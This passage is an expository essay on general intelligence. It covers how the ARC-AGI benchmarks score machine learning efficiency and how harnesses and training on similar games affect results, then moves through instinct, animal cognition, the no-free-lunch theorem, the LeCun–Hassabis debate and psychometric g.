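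The design follows the formula. Each puzzle has its own rule, so remembering old answers does not help, and comes with only a handful of examples, which limits experience. To even out priors, Chollet made the puzzles require only what developmental psychologists call core knowledge, the assumptions about objects, goals, small numbers and basic geometry that humans seem to be born with. The puzzles use no words or learned symbols such as arrows. He also kept some puzzles private so that developers could not prepare for them.

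In 2019 Chollet reported that a typical person could solve most of the puzzles without practice. ARC Prize, the foundation he later set up with Mike Knoop to run the tests, checked this more carefully for ARC-AGI-2, which appeared in March 2025 and whose puzzles often require applying several rules in sequence. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the third version, more than 400 untrained people took part in tests to make sure that humans could solve every puzzle. An average puzzle took them about five minutes, compared with half a minute on ARC-AGI-1.

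### Games without instructions

The third version, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours and has, at most, five keys, an undo button and the ability to click on a square. Nobody explains the rules or what counts as winning, so the player has to explore, learn how the game works, guess the goal and plan a way to reach it. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy enough to win by luck, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

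The games avoid numbers, letters, pictures of familiar things and conventions such as green for "go". The designers also wanted the games to differ from one another, so they checked whether a single program could solve two games and be less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. If it could, the games were probably too similar.

ARC-AGI-3 scores efficiency as well as success. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, ten people played each game for the first time, and machines are compared with the second-best of them. The score for a level is found by dividing that person's number of actions by the machine's and squaring the result. A machine that needs 100 actions where the human needed 10 gets 1 per cent, so trying everything until something works scores almost nothing. A machine that needs fewer actions than the human gets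 no bonus.

ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, meaning that people have solved every game. A typical person would still score below 100 per cent, because the second-best of ten players sets the standard and an average player would lose marks for taking more actions.

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on the foundation's 2025 competition, treats efficiency in actions as the same thing as efficiency in learning. The two are close, but the score covers only part of Chollet's formula. Actions are a reasonable measure of the experience a player gathers inside the game. But the score doesn't count thinking between moves, so a machine can consider thousands of possibilities before it presses a key. It also doesn't account for what the machine learned before the game began. Chollet's formula would count training on similar games as priors, while here that training would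 only make the machine look more efficient. The result therefore depends heavily on how new the games are.

### How the scores rose

The winner of the first ARC-AGI-1 competition, in 2020, solved about 20 per cent of the private puzzles by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the tests, scores remained below 20 per cent until 2024. They then rose quickly, as competitors kept training their models during the test and companies released models that reason step by step before answering. Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, scored 97.5 per cent in July 2026.

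Verified scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose from about 3 per cent in May 2025 to 92.5 per cent in July 2026. Between those dates, the winners of the 2025 competition scored only 24 per cent with a small model.

When ARC-AGI-3 was released, the best model scored 0.50 per cent, according to ARC Prize's revised figures. Claude Opus 4.8 later scored 1.5 per cent, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, the newsletter writer Alberto called this last result scandalously bad compared with people and scandalously good compared with other models. He added that, if the trend continued, machines would reach the maximum score by the end of the year. Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent in July. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two scores for OpenAI's next model, 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard software and 99.9 per cent with software that uses OpenAI's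 own method of managing the model's memory. The news site EconoTimes (2026) was still reporting both figures on 28 October.

### Preparing for an unfamiliar test

A developer who cannot see the private puzzles can still train a model on millions of similar ones. ARC Prize believes that this happened with the first two tests, whether or not anyone intended it. A model can invent new puzzles, solve them, check its answers and train on the reasoning that worked, until most of the real test is similar to puzzles it has trained on. As evidence, the foundation cites Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, whose reasoning matched numbers to colours exactly as ARC puzzles do, although the prompt didn't mention ARC or give the colour code.

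ARC-AGI-3 may have the same problem. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public, and so could have trained it on games of this kind without seeing the private ones. Anthropic has not explained Opus 5's improvement on the benchmark, which ARC Prize attributes to better reasoning. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 than it had on ARC-AGI-3. In one Witness game with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making a move, so it had recognised the game rather than learned it. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on the genre, though his test can't identify what Anthropic trained it on.

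This doesn't mean the scores reflect only memory. In a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a game when given a strategy that people had written for it, and 0 per cent on an unfamiliar game. A strategy for one game is evidently useless in another, so a model that does well across the private games must be using something that carries over. ARC Prize saw GPT-6 Astra write down the mechanics of each game as logical rules and invent its own shorthand to track the state of play, which is closer to Beth's map than to Alice's routes.

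Preparation makes the private games less novel, since the grid, the keys and the sequence of levels are familiar, but each game's rules are still new. Success is therefore good evidence of what Chollet calls broad generalisation, but much weaker evidence of extreme generalisation. Many human players are also prepared, because they have spent years playing video games. Quite different games that no developer expected would be a better test of both AI systems and people.

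### The software around the model

A language model needs other software, called a harness, to play a game. The harness passes it each picture, carries out its moves and determines what it remembers. ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. Its other harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and compresses long records so that they still fit. Astra scored 99.9 per cent with the adapter, at a cost of about 19,000 dollars, and 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, at a cost of about 26,000. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports from the foundation's figures that Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none". That is 34 points above its best result with the standard harness.

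OpenAI had complained about the standard harness in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after each action. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and compressed its records, the model scored 38.3 per cent. That is nearly five times the official score of 7.8 per cent, but OpenAI reports only a tripling in its title, so the two scores may not come from the same set of games.

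Chollet replied by ruling out harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He accepts general settings that every customer can use, provided that testers report the settings and the cost. This distinction is sensible because the people who wrote the strategy in the Duke test had done the learning for the model, whereas a memory of the model's own reasoning contains only what the model found out about the game itself.

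For the same reason, the harness should not change the game. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) treats the description an agent receives, the pictures it sees and the actions it can take as parts of the environment. A harness that adds a helpful description or leaves out the pictures therefore sets a different task, so a fair comparison between agents has to keep all three fixed.

Astra's two scores are useful for different comparisons. Its 62.7 per cent should be compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, because both models used the standard harness. The 99.9 per cent it scored with the adapter seems fairer for a comparison with people, since a human player does not forget her reasoning after every move. The model and its memory system achieved that score together. The definition of an agent allows us to count the two as one mind, but then we shouldn't credit the result to the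 model alone.

### Why ARC Prize does not call it general

OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3", meaning that the test can no longer show improvement. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people may look back on the model as the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). ARC Prize said it was "not claiming that it is AGI", and Knoop wrote that evidence for AGI was still lacking.

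The foundation's paper had set separate standards for beating ARC-AGI-3 and for AGI before Astra existed, so this is not moving the goalposts again, though it can look that way. Beating ARC-AGI-3 requires matching human efficiency on games the machine has not seen. AGI requires being able to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and a few dozen grid games are a small sample of those skills.

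They are also an easy sample in some respects. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the organisers' view that closed, deterministic puzzles do not capture the open-ended complexity of the real world. In ARC-AGI-3, the same move in the same position always has the same result, nothing changes while the player thinks, and each level can be won. A woman setting up a business has none of these advantages, and her customers may lie to her. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, the cognitive scientist Marcus (2026) was impressed that Astra builds explicit models of the games, but he thought the key question was how robust this ability is, and he expected many problems in open-ended tasks. OpenAI defines AGI in terms of economic work, but EconoTimes notes that the company published no result for Astra on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks.

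ARC Prize is cautious about the word, but Chollet said that progress had been twice as fast as he predicted and brought forward his forecast for AGI, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026).

The score can't show that a machine is much more intelligent than humans, because it stops at 100 per cent however few actions the machine takes. The number of actions is more informative. Astra used fewer than the median human on 96 per cent of levels, and Live Science reports that it used 51.7 per cent fewer on average than the people who solved them. By this measure of learning, a machine is well ahead of typical people at this one kind of game, but the measure doesn't count the thinking between moves or the training beforehand.

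### Learning that lasts

ARC-AGI-3 rewards learning within a game. A player who forgets what they learned in the first level will struggle with the fourth, but the score does not depend on whether they remember anything after the game ends. Chollet's formula also treats each task as a fresh start. He did this for simplicity and says others could extend it to lifelong learning, in which a system carries what it learned in one task into the next.

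People learn in both ways. A new nurse learns the routine of a ward in a few days, and after ten years she also knows which symptoms usually turn out to be serious and which colleague to call at night. If her knowledge went back every night to what it was on her first morning, she would never become an experienced nurse, however quickly she relearned the routine.

Developers have ways around this. Software can save a model's notes for later tasks, and a developer can train the next model on records of the last one's work. The developer can then copy the result so that a thousand machines share the experience of one, which isn't possible with people. How well these methods work is a separate question from how fast a machine learns a new game, because a machine could learn any single job faster than any person and still fall behind someone who had kept what she learned from twenty years of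 jobs.

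## Instinct, and whether any mind is general

An instinct is a skill that evolution has largely built in, so the animal doesn't have to learn it. A bee is born able to build a hive, and a beaver is born with an instinct for building dams. GreaterWrong's *General intelligence*, an encyclopedia entry on the concept, contrasts these animals with a human who looks at both and imagines a gigantic dam with a honeycomb structure inside it. She was born with neither skill, so she had to notice what makes a honeycomb strong and see that it would also be useful in a dam.

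Whether the bee is intelligent depends on which of two meanings we use. The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby (2002) call them dedicated and improvisational intelligence in *Unraveling the Enigma of Human Intelligence*. A mental program has dedicated intelligence if it is well designed for solving a fixed set of problems that the animal's ancestors met repeatedly. Improvisational intelligence also requires parts that can exploit new or temporary conditions.

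Dedicated intelligence can be impressive. A desert ant that has wandered far over ground with few landmarks goes home in a straight line, because its brain has combined the directions and distances of the whole outward trip. Dedicated intelligence can also be very simple. The smell of butyric acid, which only mammals give off, makes a tick drop from its tree, and it usually lands on an animal whose blood it can drink. A direct link from the tick's smell receptors to its motor nerves is enough to produce this behavior. Nothing inside the tick represents a mammal, blood or any other goal, even though it looks as if it were hunting.

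Cosmides and Tooby use the term for single programs rather than whole animals. They reject ranking species from less to more intelligent, because a bee is very good at foraging among flowers but can't navigate by the stars the way some migrating birds can.

As AI researchers usually define intelligence, an instinct is at most a small part of it, because it works on only one kind of problem. Under Legg and Hutter's formula, the tick would earn some score in environments that reward dropping at the right smell, and none in most others. It would score even lower under Chollet's, because he counts built-in knowledge as a prior rather than as intelligence.

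### Where instinct stops working

Human colour vision shows why instinct alone isn't enough in new environments. A banana looks yellow at noon and at sunset, although at sunset it reflects far more red light than yellow. The visual system corrects for the change in light, and evolution shaped this correction around the changes that sunlight, cloud and forest shade produce. The correction fails under sodium street lamps, which give off a spectrum none of our ancestors ever saw, and red, green and blue cars all look a muddy brown.

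Other animals make similar mistakes. A male robin will attack a tuft of red feathers as if it were a rival. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) describes digger wasps that measure a hole before putting a larva and its food inside. A wasp that is interrupted at any point has to start the whole sequence again.

In the ancestral environment, red feathers nearly always belonged to another robin, so a robin only had to react to the feathers. When it sees red feathers without a robin, it has no other way to check whether its reaction makes sense. A man looking for his red car under sodium lamps can't rely on color either, but he can read the number plates instead. None of his ancestors ever did that, and he may never have done it before himself.

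But evolution also produces ways of learning, so instinct and learning are not simple opposites. Rats that feel sick tend to avoid what they ate recently, especially if it was unfamiliar. This rule, along with their caution in sampling new food, often lets them survive poisons they haven't evolved to recognise. An instinct can therefore handle new examples of an old problem, but not a new kind of problem. The rule about nausea, for example, doesn't help a rat find its way through a maze.

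Instincts do not necessarily make a mind less flexible. Cosmides and Tooby argue against the traditional view that humans became intelligent by losing their instincts and relying on general-purpose learning. Babies of two and a half months already expect solid objects not to pass through one another. A baby without this expectation would have to consider that objects might behave like drops of mercury, and would learn much more slowly. Cosmides and Tooby suggest that improvisation became possible when evolution combined many dedicated programs and added machinery to track where each piece of information applies. They admit that how this works is still a deep puzzle.

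### Trained intuition

People with "good instincts" for trouble have usually learned them. An experienced chess player sees a good move at once, but this ability too is learned rather than inborn.

Burkart and colleagues call evolved programs "primary modules" and skills that have become automatic through practice "secondary modules". Both work quickly and with little effort, so they are hard to tell apart by watching one individual. Comparing several individuals helps, because an evolved skill appears throughout a species, while a learned one depends on what each individual has practised. For instance, chimpanzees from communities that use tools automatically see a stick as a possible tool, but genetically similar chimpanzees from other communities do not. The psychologist Keith Stanovich puts both kinds of automatic skill into one part of his three-part model of the mind.

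Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein came from opposite sides of the debate over whether to trust trained intuition. Kahneman had studied the mistakes of confident experts, and Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds without comparing options. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that an expert's intuition can be trusted only if the environment is regular enough for the available cues to predict what will happen, and the expert has had enough practice, with feedback, to learn those cues.

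A nurse on a ward for premature babies can meet both conditions, because she sees many babies, infections have early signs, and she soon finds out whether a baby was ill. Someone who makes long-range political forecasts meets neither, because the events are barely predictable and the results come too late to learn from. An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions hold.

Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and his predictions came true because he didn't wash his hands between patients and was infecting them.

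Trained intuition, like instinct, can fail when conditions change. A fire commander's sense of when a floor will give way may be wrong in a building made of materials that burn differently. But he can learn about the new materials in months, whereas an instinct changes only over many generations. His intuition comes from his ability to learn, so it is better evidence of intelligence than the tick's reflex, even though both work without conscious reasoning.

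### Walking and calculus

Most people find it easier to learn to walk than to learn calculus, but machine builders have found walking harder to reproduce. In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could more easily match adults on intelligence tests than one-year-olds at perception and movement, which is now called Moravec's paradox. He attributed this to evolution, since animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is very recent. Evolution has made crossing a cluttered room so effortless that people don't notice how much computation it takes.

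*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) still uses locomotion and chess to illustrate the paradox. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and one of the paper's four authors, had argued in December 2025 that computers mastered calculus decades ago while robots still couldn't do what any cat can do. The striking results from language models in 2026 do little to weaken his argument. GPT-6 Astra may need fewer moves than the median person to learn an unfamiliar grid game, but the game doesn't require climbing stairs or picking up slippery objects. Robots have improved, and one that can walk or fold a shirt is no longer remarkable, but it is harder to match a cat, which can jump onto a shelf it has never seen and land between the glasses.

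If we count skilled movement as a kind of intelligence, machines have lagged badly behind humans in it. This doesn't matter to someone who takes "much more intelligent than humans" to mean better at science, except where the science requires manual work. Someone who takes it to mean better at nearly everything has to decide whether that includes physical work such as plumbing.

The paradox also casts doubt on how general human intelligence is. If walking feels easy only because evolution prepared us for it, then our sense that we can turn our minds to anything could be an illusion too.

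### Children, chimpanzees and orangutans

One way to find out is to compare humans with other apes. If humans simply have more general intelligence, they should do better at every kind of mental task by about the same amount. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested this in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* by giving the same 16 tasks to German children aged two and a half, chimpanzees in African sanctuaries, and orangutans at a care centre in Indonesia. The children could already talk but were years away from school.

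The physical tasks involved space, quantities and causes. One, for example, required keeping track of a reward while someone moved the cups hiding it. The social tasks involved learning from others, communicating, and working out what someone was looking at or trying to do.

| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number tested | 105 | 106 | 32 |
| Physical tasks, average correct | 68% | 68% | 59% |
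| Social tasks, average correct | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Solving a problem after seeing the solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |

Children and chimpanzees did equally well on the physical tasks overall, but the chimpanzees were much better at using a stick, and the children were better at judging from a noise or a shape where a reward was hidden. On the social tasks, the children scored about twice as high as either ape species. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans evolved special skills for learning from and communicating with one another, and that these skills let children learn everything else that people in their culture know. They expect a child who grew up outside any human culture would develop few distinctively human abilities.

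The size of the social gap depends partly on how the researchers averaged the results. Learning from a demonstration, which they tested with just three trials, makes up a third of the social score. Without it, the children's lead over the chimpanzees falls from 38 percentage points to 20. That is still a large difference, and the children led on both of the other groups of social tasks.

Another possible objection is that humans designed and ran the tests, so the apes had to learn from and communicate with another species. Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies with these tasks found no significant effect of using a human partner. They also found that the children were shyer than the apes with new people and objects. They are less sure that the human advantage is specifically social. The children also did well at working out hidden causes in some of the physical tasks. Another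 person's intention is a hidden cause too, so humans may be better at reasoning about hidden causes in general.

The experiment is good evidence against the idea that human toddlers simply have more of every mental ability than chimpanzees. It is weaker evidence against general intelligence in adults, since human adults can learn subjects such as physics and chimpanzees can't. Someone who can learn from other people can learn navigation from a sailor and algebra from a teacher, so a specialised social skill could make a mind much more general.

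GreaterWrong emphasises what humans can eventually do. The same species landed probes on Mars and proved Fermat's Last Theorem, and evolution prepared it for neither. This suggests that very different tasks require some of the same mental work. In Herrmann and colleagues' explanation of how people came to do so much of that work, culture plays a larger part than any individual brain.

### A general factor in animals

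Other researchers look for general intelligence by comparing individuals within a species. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and the general factor, g, is a statistical summary of this pattern. If mice that are quick to learn a maze are also quick at unrelated tasks, mice have such a factor too.

Burkart and colleagues reviewed studies of this kind and found them consistent with general intelligence in rodents and primates. They caution that a statistical factor is not necessarily flexible reasoning, so researchers have to check whether animals with high scores also solve new problems and adapt better. This evidence is increasingly good for rodents but surprisingly scarce for primates and birds. They conclude that the minds of humans and other vertebrates combine evolved modules with skills that each animal builds through general learning, in proportions that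 probably vary widely between species.

The journal published their review with 28 commentaries, some of them sharply critical. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, object that general intelligence is "a statistical abstraction, not a cognitive trait". Arden and Zietsch (2017) state their main objection in their title, *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*, and also have concerns about ranking species by cognitive ability.

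The objection is that healthy, well-fed mice might do better on every test without having any single ability that all the tests require. Cars show a similar pattern. Those with good brakes also tend to have good lights and good tyres, because some owners look after their cars better than others. A statistician would find a general factor of car quality, even though no single part does the braking, the lighting and the gripping.

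It would also be a mistake to infer from the absence of a general factor that mice have no general capacity for learning. If every mouse had the same capacity, it would produce no differences between them and therefore no factor, even though they were all using it. GreaterWrong similarly argues that someone who wants to build the first aeroplane should ask how birds stay in the air at all, not why some pigeons fly better than others.

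For the same reason, a comparison between species needs its own evidence. Even if a general factor explained why one rat learns faster than another, it wouldn't follow that humans differ from rats by having more of it. Another commentary, *“Birdbrains” should not be ignored in studying the evolution of g* (2017), argues that Burkart and colleagues rely too heavily on mammals when there is substantial evidence from birds. Birds and mammals have been evolving separately for about 300 million years, so if both have general intelligence, either it is very old or it evolved more than once.

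### The no-free-lunch theorem

A mathematical result seems to settle whether any mind is general. Goldfeder and colleagues cite the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997 for search and optimisation. A closely related theorem shows that no learning method does better than any other on cases it has not yet seen, when performance is averaged over all possible problems, weighted equally.

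Suppose a program is given three bits, each 0 or 1, and has to predict the fourth. The sixteen possible four-bit sequences form eight pairs that differ only in the last bit, such as 0100 and 0101. A program given 010 makes the same prediction for both, so it gets one right and one wrong. The same happens with every pair, so the program gets eight of the sixteen right whatever rule it follows.

The table compares three rules. The last one predicts another repeat if the second and third bits match, and another change if they don't.

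| Rule | Right on all 16 sequences | Right on 0000, 1111, 0101 and 1010 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last bit | 8 of 16 | 2 of 4 |
| Predict the opposite of the last bit | 8 of 16 | 2 of 4 |
| Continue the pattern | 8 of 16 | 4 of 4 |

Averaged over all sixteen sequences, no rule does better than guessing. But counting every sequence equally means assuming that earlier events have no bearing on later ones. If that were true, nobody could learn anything, and a doctor with thirty years' experience would do no better than chance.

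The right-hand column shows a world where only the four regular sequences occur. There, the third rule is always right, while each of the simpler rules works for only one kind of pattern. The third rule is the most general of the three, and it does best because this world has structure.

The theorem therefore shows that every successful learner has to assume something about its world, but not that the assumption has to be narrow. The assumption that patterns tend to continue is useful in astronomy, farming and social life, and Legg and Hutter make a similar assumption when they give simple environments more weight.

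Goldfeder and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion. They say that a learner with finite energy must divide it among its tasks, so the energy for each task approaches zero as the number of tasks approaches infinity. This argument relies on a limit on resources, which isn't part of the theorem, and it works only if the tasks have little in common. A student who learns algebra, for example, can use it in both physics and economics without learning it again.

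### LeCun and Hassabis

These questions became a public quarrel in December 2025. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reported that LeCun, who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is "no such thing as general intelligence". He argued that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us.

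Chess was his main example. Good play requires exploring a huge tree of possible moves, and human memory is too small for it. Goldfeder and colleagues later added that even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best player in history, is good at chess only by human standards. Writing a program that plays much better than he does is no longer particularly hard.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree in what it learns, as the no-free-lunch theorem implies. But he called brains "extremely general", because they are approximately Turing machines. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that can carry out any step-by-step calculation, given enough time and memory. Hassabis argued that such a system could learn anything computable if it also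 had enough data. Elon Musk sided with him.

The appeal to Turing machines doesn't help much. A home computer from 1985 could also calculate anything computable if it had unlimited time and memory, so this kind of generality doesn't distinguish a physicist from an old computer. Goldfeder and colleagues similarly object that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, and can deal with only an infinitesimal fraction of all possible problems. They conclude that we feel general because we can't see our blind spots.

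That fraction isn't a good measure of generality either. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers. The number of rules that turn each set into a single yes or no is therefore 2 to the power of 1,024, which has 309 digits. Nearly all of these rules are so irregular that stating one requires listing about a thousand separate results. A mind that can't learn them is missing very little, because a rule that someone needs in medicine or engineering almost always has some pattern.

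Hassabis was more persuasive when he returned to chess. He thought it remarkable that creatures whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering could invent the game, along with science and the Boeing 747. Yudkowsky and Soares give a similar example on the If Anyone Builds It website. A peregrine falcon dives through the air at 240 miles an hour and a sperm whale dives miles below the surface, but neither can do what the other does. Humans have flown faster and dived deeper than either in machines they designed. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that people are not universal, since unaided people can't match the best chess programs, and they treat generality as a matter of degree.

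LeCun's examples show that humans are not universal, but Hassabis had not claimed they were. A human can still be more general than a chess program. For example, humans who are bad at chess wrote the programs that beat them, and writing software is something no chess program has done.

### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

In their 2026 paper, Goldfeder and colleagues proposed replacing artificial general intelligence as a goal with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". A system with this intelligence can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans can't. The system need not be good at everything from the start, and they would measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills.

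They arrived at this by testing whether existing definitions give the field a goal that is achievable, consistent with its own wording, and possible to assess. They think that definitions based on human abilities are inconsistent with their wording, because humans are not general, and that OpenAI's can't be assessed, because testing performance on most economically valuable work would take an ever-growing list of tasks. They consider Legg and Hutter's definition unachievable, since no finite machine could do well in all computable environments. But Legg and Hutter proposed a scale, which can be useful even if nothing reaches the top.

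The new definition is close to Chollet's, as Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge, but they object to his calling such an ability general and using humans as the benchmark. Their definition also has the weighting problem, because they limit the tasks to those with "utility" but leave others to define utility.

Their definition keeps much more generality than the dispute suggests. A machine that could learn to beat people at every human task would be more general than any human, and once it had learned enough of those tasks, it would also meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. LeCun and Hassabis disagree about what to call such a machine and how to build it, but both treat it as a sensible goal.

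### Whether generality costs too much

Goldfeder and colleagues expect specialised AIs to outperform general ones. They write that the AI that folds our proteins should not be the one that folds our laundry. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, on his blog The Technium, Kelly also argues that a general-purpose mind can't outperform specialised ones, because every design involves trade-offs. He compares a general mind to a Swiss army knife that does many things adequately and none of them well.

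There is good evidence for trade-offs. Cosmides and Tooby point out that a heart can't do the work of a liver and a screwdriver is no good for cutting planks. A neural network trained on several tasks sometimes gets worse at some of them because they compete for its capacity, which researchers call negative transfer. AlphaFold, which transformed the prediction of protein shapes, was designed for that one job. Even some large models that look general send each query to specialised groups of their internal parameters.

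A mind without built-in answers has other disadvantages. Burkart and colleagues point out that it needs a lot of brain tissue, which uses a lot of energy. It also has to work out which of the many things around it deserve attention and choose among an enormous number of possible responses, quickly enough to escape a predator. Young animals avoid some of this work by copying their mothers, and practice turns slow reasoning into fast habit.

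But the trade-off applies most strictly to designs that have the same resources and whose tasks have little in common. When tasks share a structure, training on one can improve performance on another. The best method for a task can also be a general one. Yudkowsky and Soares note that a variant of the first algorithm to master Go broke records in chess, where programmers had spent decades on specialised work, and also excelled at Atari games. The developers trained a separate copy for each game, so the result is better evidence for general learning methods than for a single player that is good at everything.

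Goldfeder and colleagues accept part of this. They agree with the "bitter lesson" that methods which exploit more computing power tend to beat methods that rely on human knowledge of the subject. Future developers may therefore need to know less about proteins, but Goldfeder and colleagues still expect a system that concentrates on proteins to do best.

A specialized program can always outperform a general mind at some task. GreaterWrong describes a program that stores a long random string and is asked to recover it from a scrambled version. If the scrambling is secure, this trivial program succeeds at a task no general mind can do, however intelligent, but nobody would conclude from this that it is smarter than a physicist.

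Kelly's Swiss army knife is also a poor comparison because it can't make a specialized tool, such as a saw. A human engineer can design a better dam than any beaver can build, although the beaver is the specialist. A general mind can study a subject until it becomes a specialist, or build a specialist and use it as a tool, as biologists do with AlphaFold.

A general machine could be worse than Stockfish at chess and worse than AlphaFold at predicting protein structures, and still be better than every human at both. So general machines could outperform people even if the best specialised machine always beat the best general one. LeCun's argument makes this easier to believe, because if evolution specialised people for hunter-gatherer life, they are not specialists in most modern work. GreaterWrong points out that human programmers have to make do with parts of the brain that evolved for seeing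 and hearing, and gives this as one reason they are so bad at writing programs.

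## One human ability or several

For more than a century, psychologists have given the same people many different mental tests, and they find that people who do well on one test tend to do well on the others too. The woman who argues well but misreads her husband, and her brother with the opposite strengths, might suggest a trade-off between abilities, but on average there isn't one.

The English psychologist Charles Spearman reported this in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904). He tested how finely village schoolchildren could tell apart sounds, lights and weights, and had three people judge how clever each child was. He calculated the correlation between each of the three senses and each of the three judgements. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1. It is 1 when two sets of scores rise together perfectly, 0 when they are unrelated, and negative when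 one tends to fall as the other rises. If sharp senses had nothing to do with cleverness, about half of the nine correlations should have been negative. All nine were positive, and they averaged 0.38.

Later psychologists found the same pattern, which they call the positive manifold, in tests of vocabulary, memory, arithmetic and spatial reasoning. *Defining intelligence* (Gignac and Szodorai, 2024) puts the average correlation between mental tests at about 0.45 to 0.50. Even with a correlation of 0.5, a third of the people who are above average on one test are below average on the other, if the scores follow a bell curve.

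### How one factor summarises many tests

Spearman supposed that every mental test draws on one general ability, which he called g, and on a specific ability that matters only for that test. In modern notation, a person's score on test i is:

$$\text{score}_i = \lambda_i \, g + s_i$$

Here λ is the test's loading, which is its correlation with g, and s is the specific part. The specific parts are uncorrelated with each other, so two tests can correlate only through g, and their correlation is the product of their loadings.

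Invented loadings for three tests show how this works.

| Test | Loading on g | Loading squared | Correlation with vocabulary | Correlation with shape puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.8 | 0.64 | – | 0.56 |
| Shape puzzles | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.56 | – |
| Arithmetic | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.42 |

The correlation between vocabulary and shape puzzles is the product of their loadings, 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, and the other two correlations are calculated the same way. A test's squared loading is the share of its variance (a measure of how much people's scores differ) that g accounts for. The three squares average 0.497, so g accounts for about half the variance in this set of tests. In real sets of tests, the figure is usually between 35 and 50 per cent, according to Gignac and Szodorai.

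Psychologists can observe the correlations but not the loadings, so they calculate the loadings from the correlations. In the example, 0.56 × 0.48 ÷ 0.42 = 0.64, and the square root of 0.64 is vocabulary's loading, 0.8. This procedure, a simple case of factor analysis, will nearly always find loadings that fit three positively correlated tests, so a good fit proves little. A fourth test provides a real check, because if its loading is 0.5, it should correlate with the other three at 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30.

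Spearman's theory often failed this check. For example, two vocabulary tests that each have a loading of 0.8 should correlate at 0.64. But similar tests tended to correlate more strongly than their loadings implied, so they must share something that the other tests lack.

### Carroll's three layers

The psychologist John Carroll's model included both the general factor and these extra links. For *Human Cognitive Abilities* (1993), he reanalysed more than 460 sets of test results and arranged the abilities he found in three layers. The bottom layer contains narrow abilities, such as reading comprehension or working out a rule from examples. Narrow abilities that correlate strongly form the broad abilities in the middle layer. The broad abilities also correlate, so the top layer is g. Many psychologists now use a later version of the model with 17 broad abilities, including memory, processing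 speed and smell. Psychologists have also asked whether emotional intelligence should be one of them.

Two of the broad abilities matter most for comparing minds. Fluid intelligence is the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, and crystallised intelligence is the knowledge and verbal skill that people build up through experience. Raymond Cattell, who introduced the distinction, thought that people acquire crystallised intelligence by using their fluid intelligence to learn. Fluid intelligence peaks in early adulthood, while crystallised intelligence tends to keep growing. A student may therefore be quicker than her professor at a puzzle new to them both, even though the professor knows far more.

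The student would rank higher than the professor by Chollet's definition of intelligence but lower on a test of skill, so part of the dispute over how to measure machines already arises when we compare people. Psychologists disagree about the distinction between fluid and crystallised intelligence. Johnson and Bouchard (2005) regard fluid intelligence and g as effectively equivalent, and question whether the distinction is still useful.

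Some psychologists accept the lower layers but reject the top one. John Horn, Cattell's student, preferred a model in which the broad abilities are correlated but have no general factor above them. The correlations are much less controversial than the explanation for them. Gignac and Szodorai report that there is still no consensus on g, although scholars broadly agree that human intelligence has many dimensions.

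### Gardner's eight intelligences

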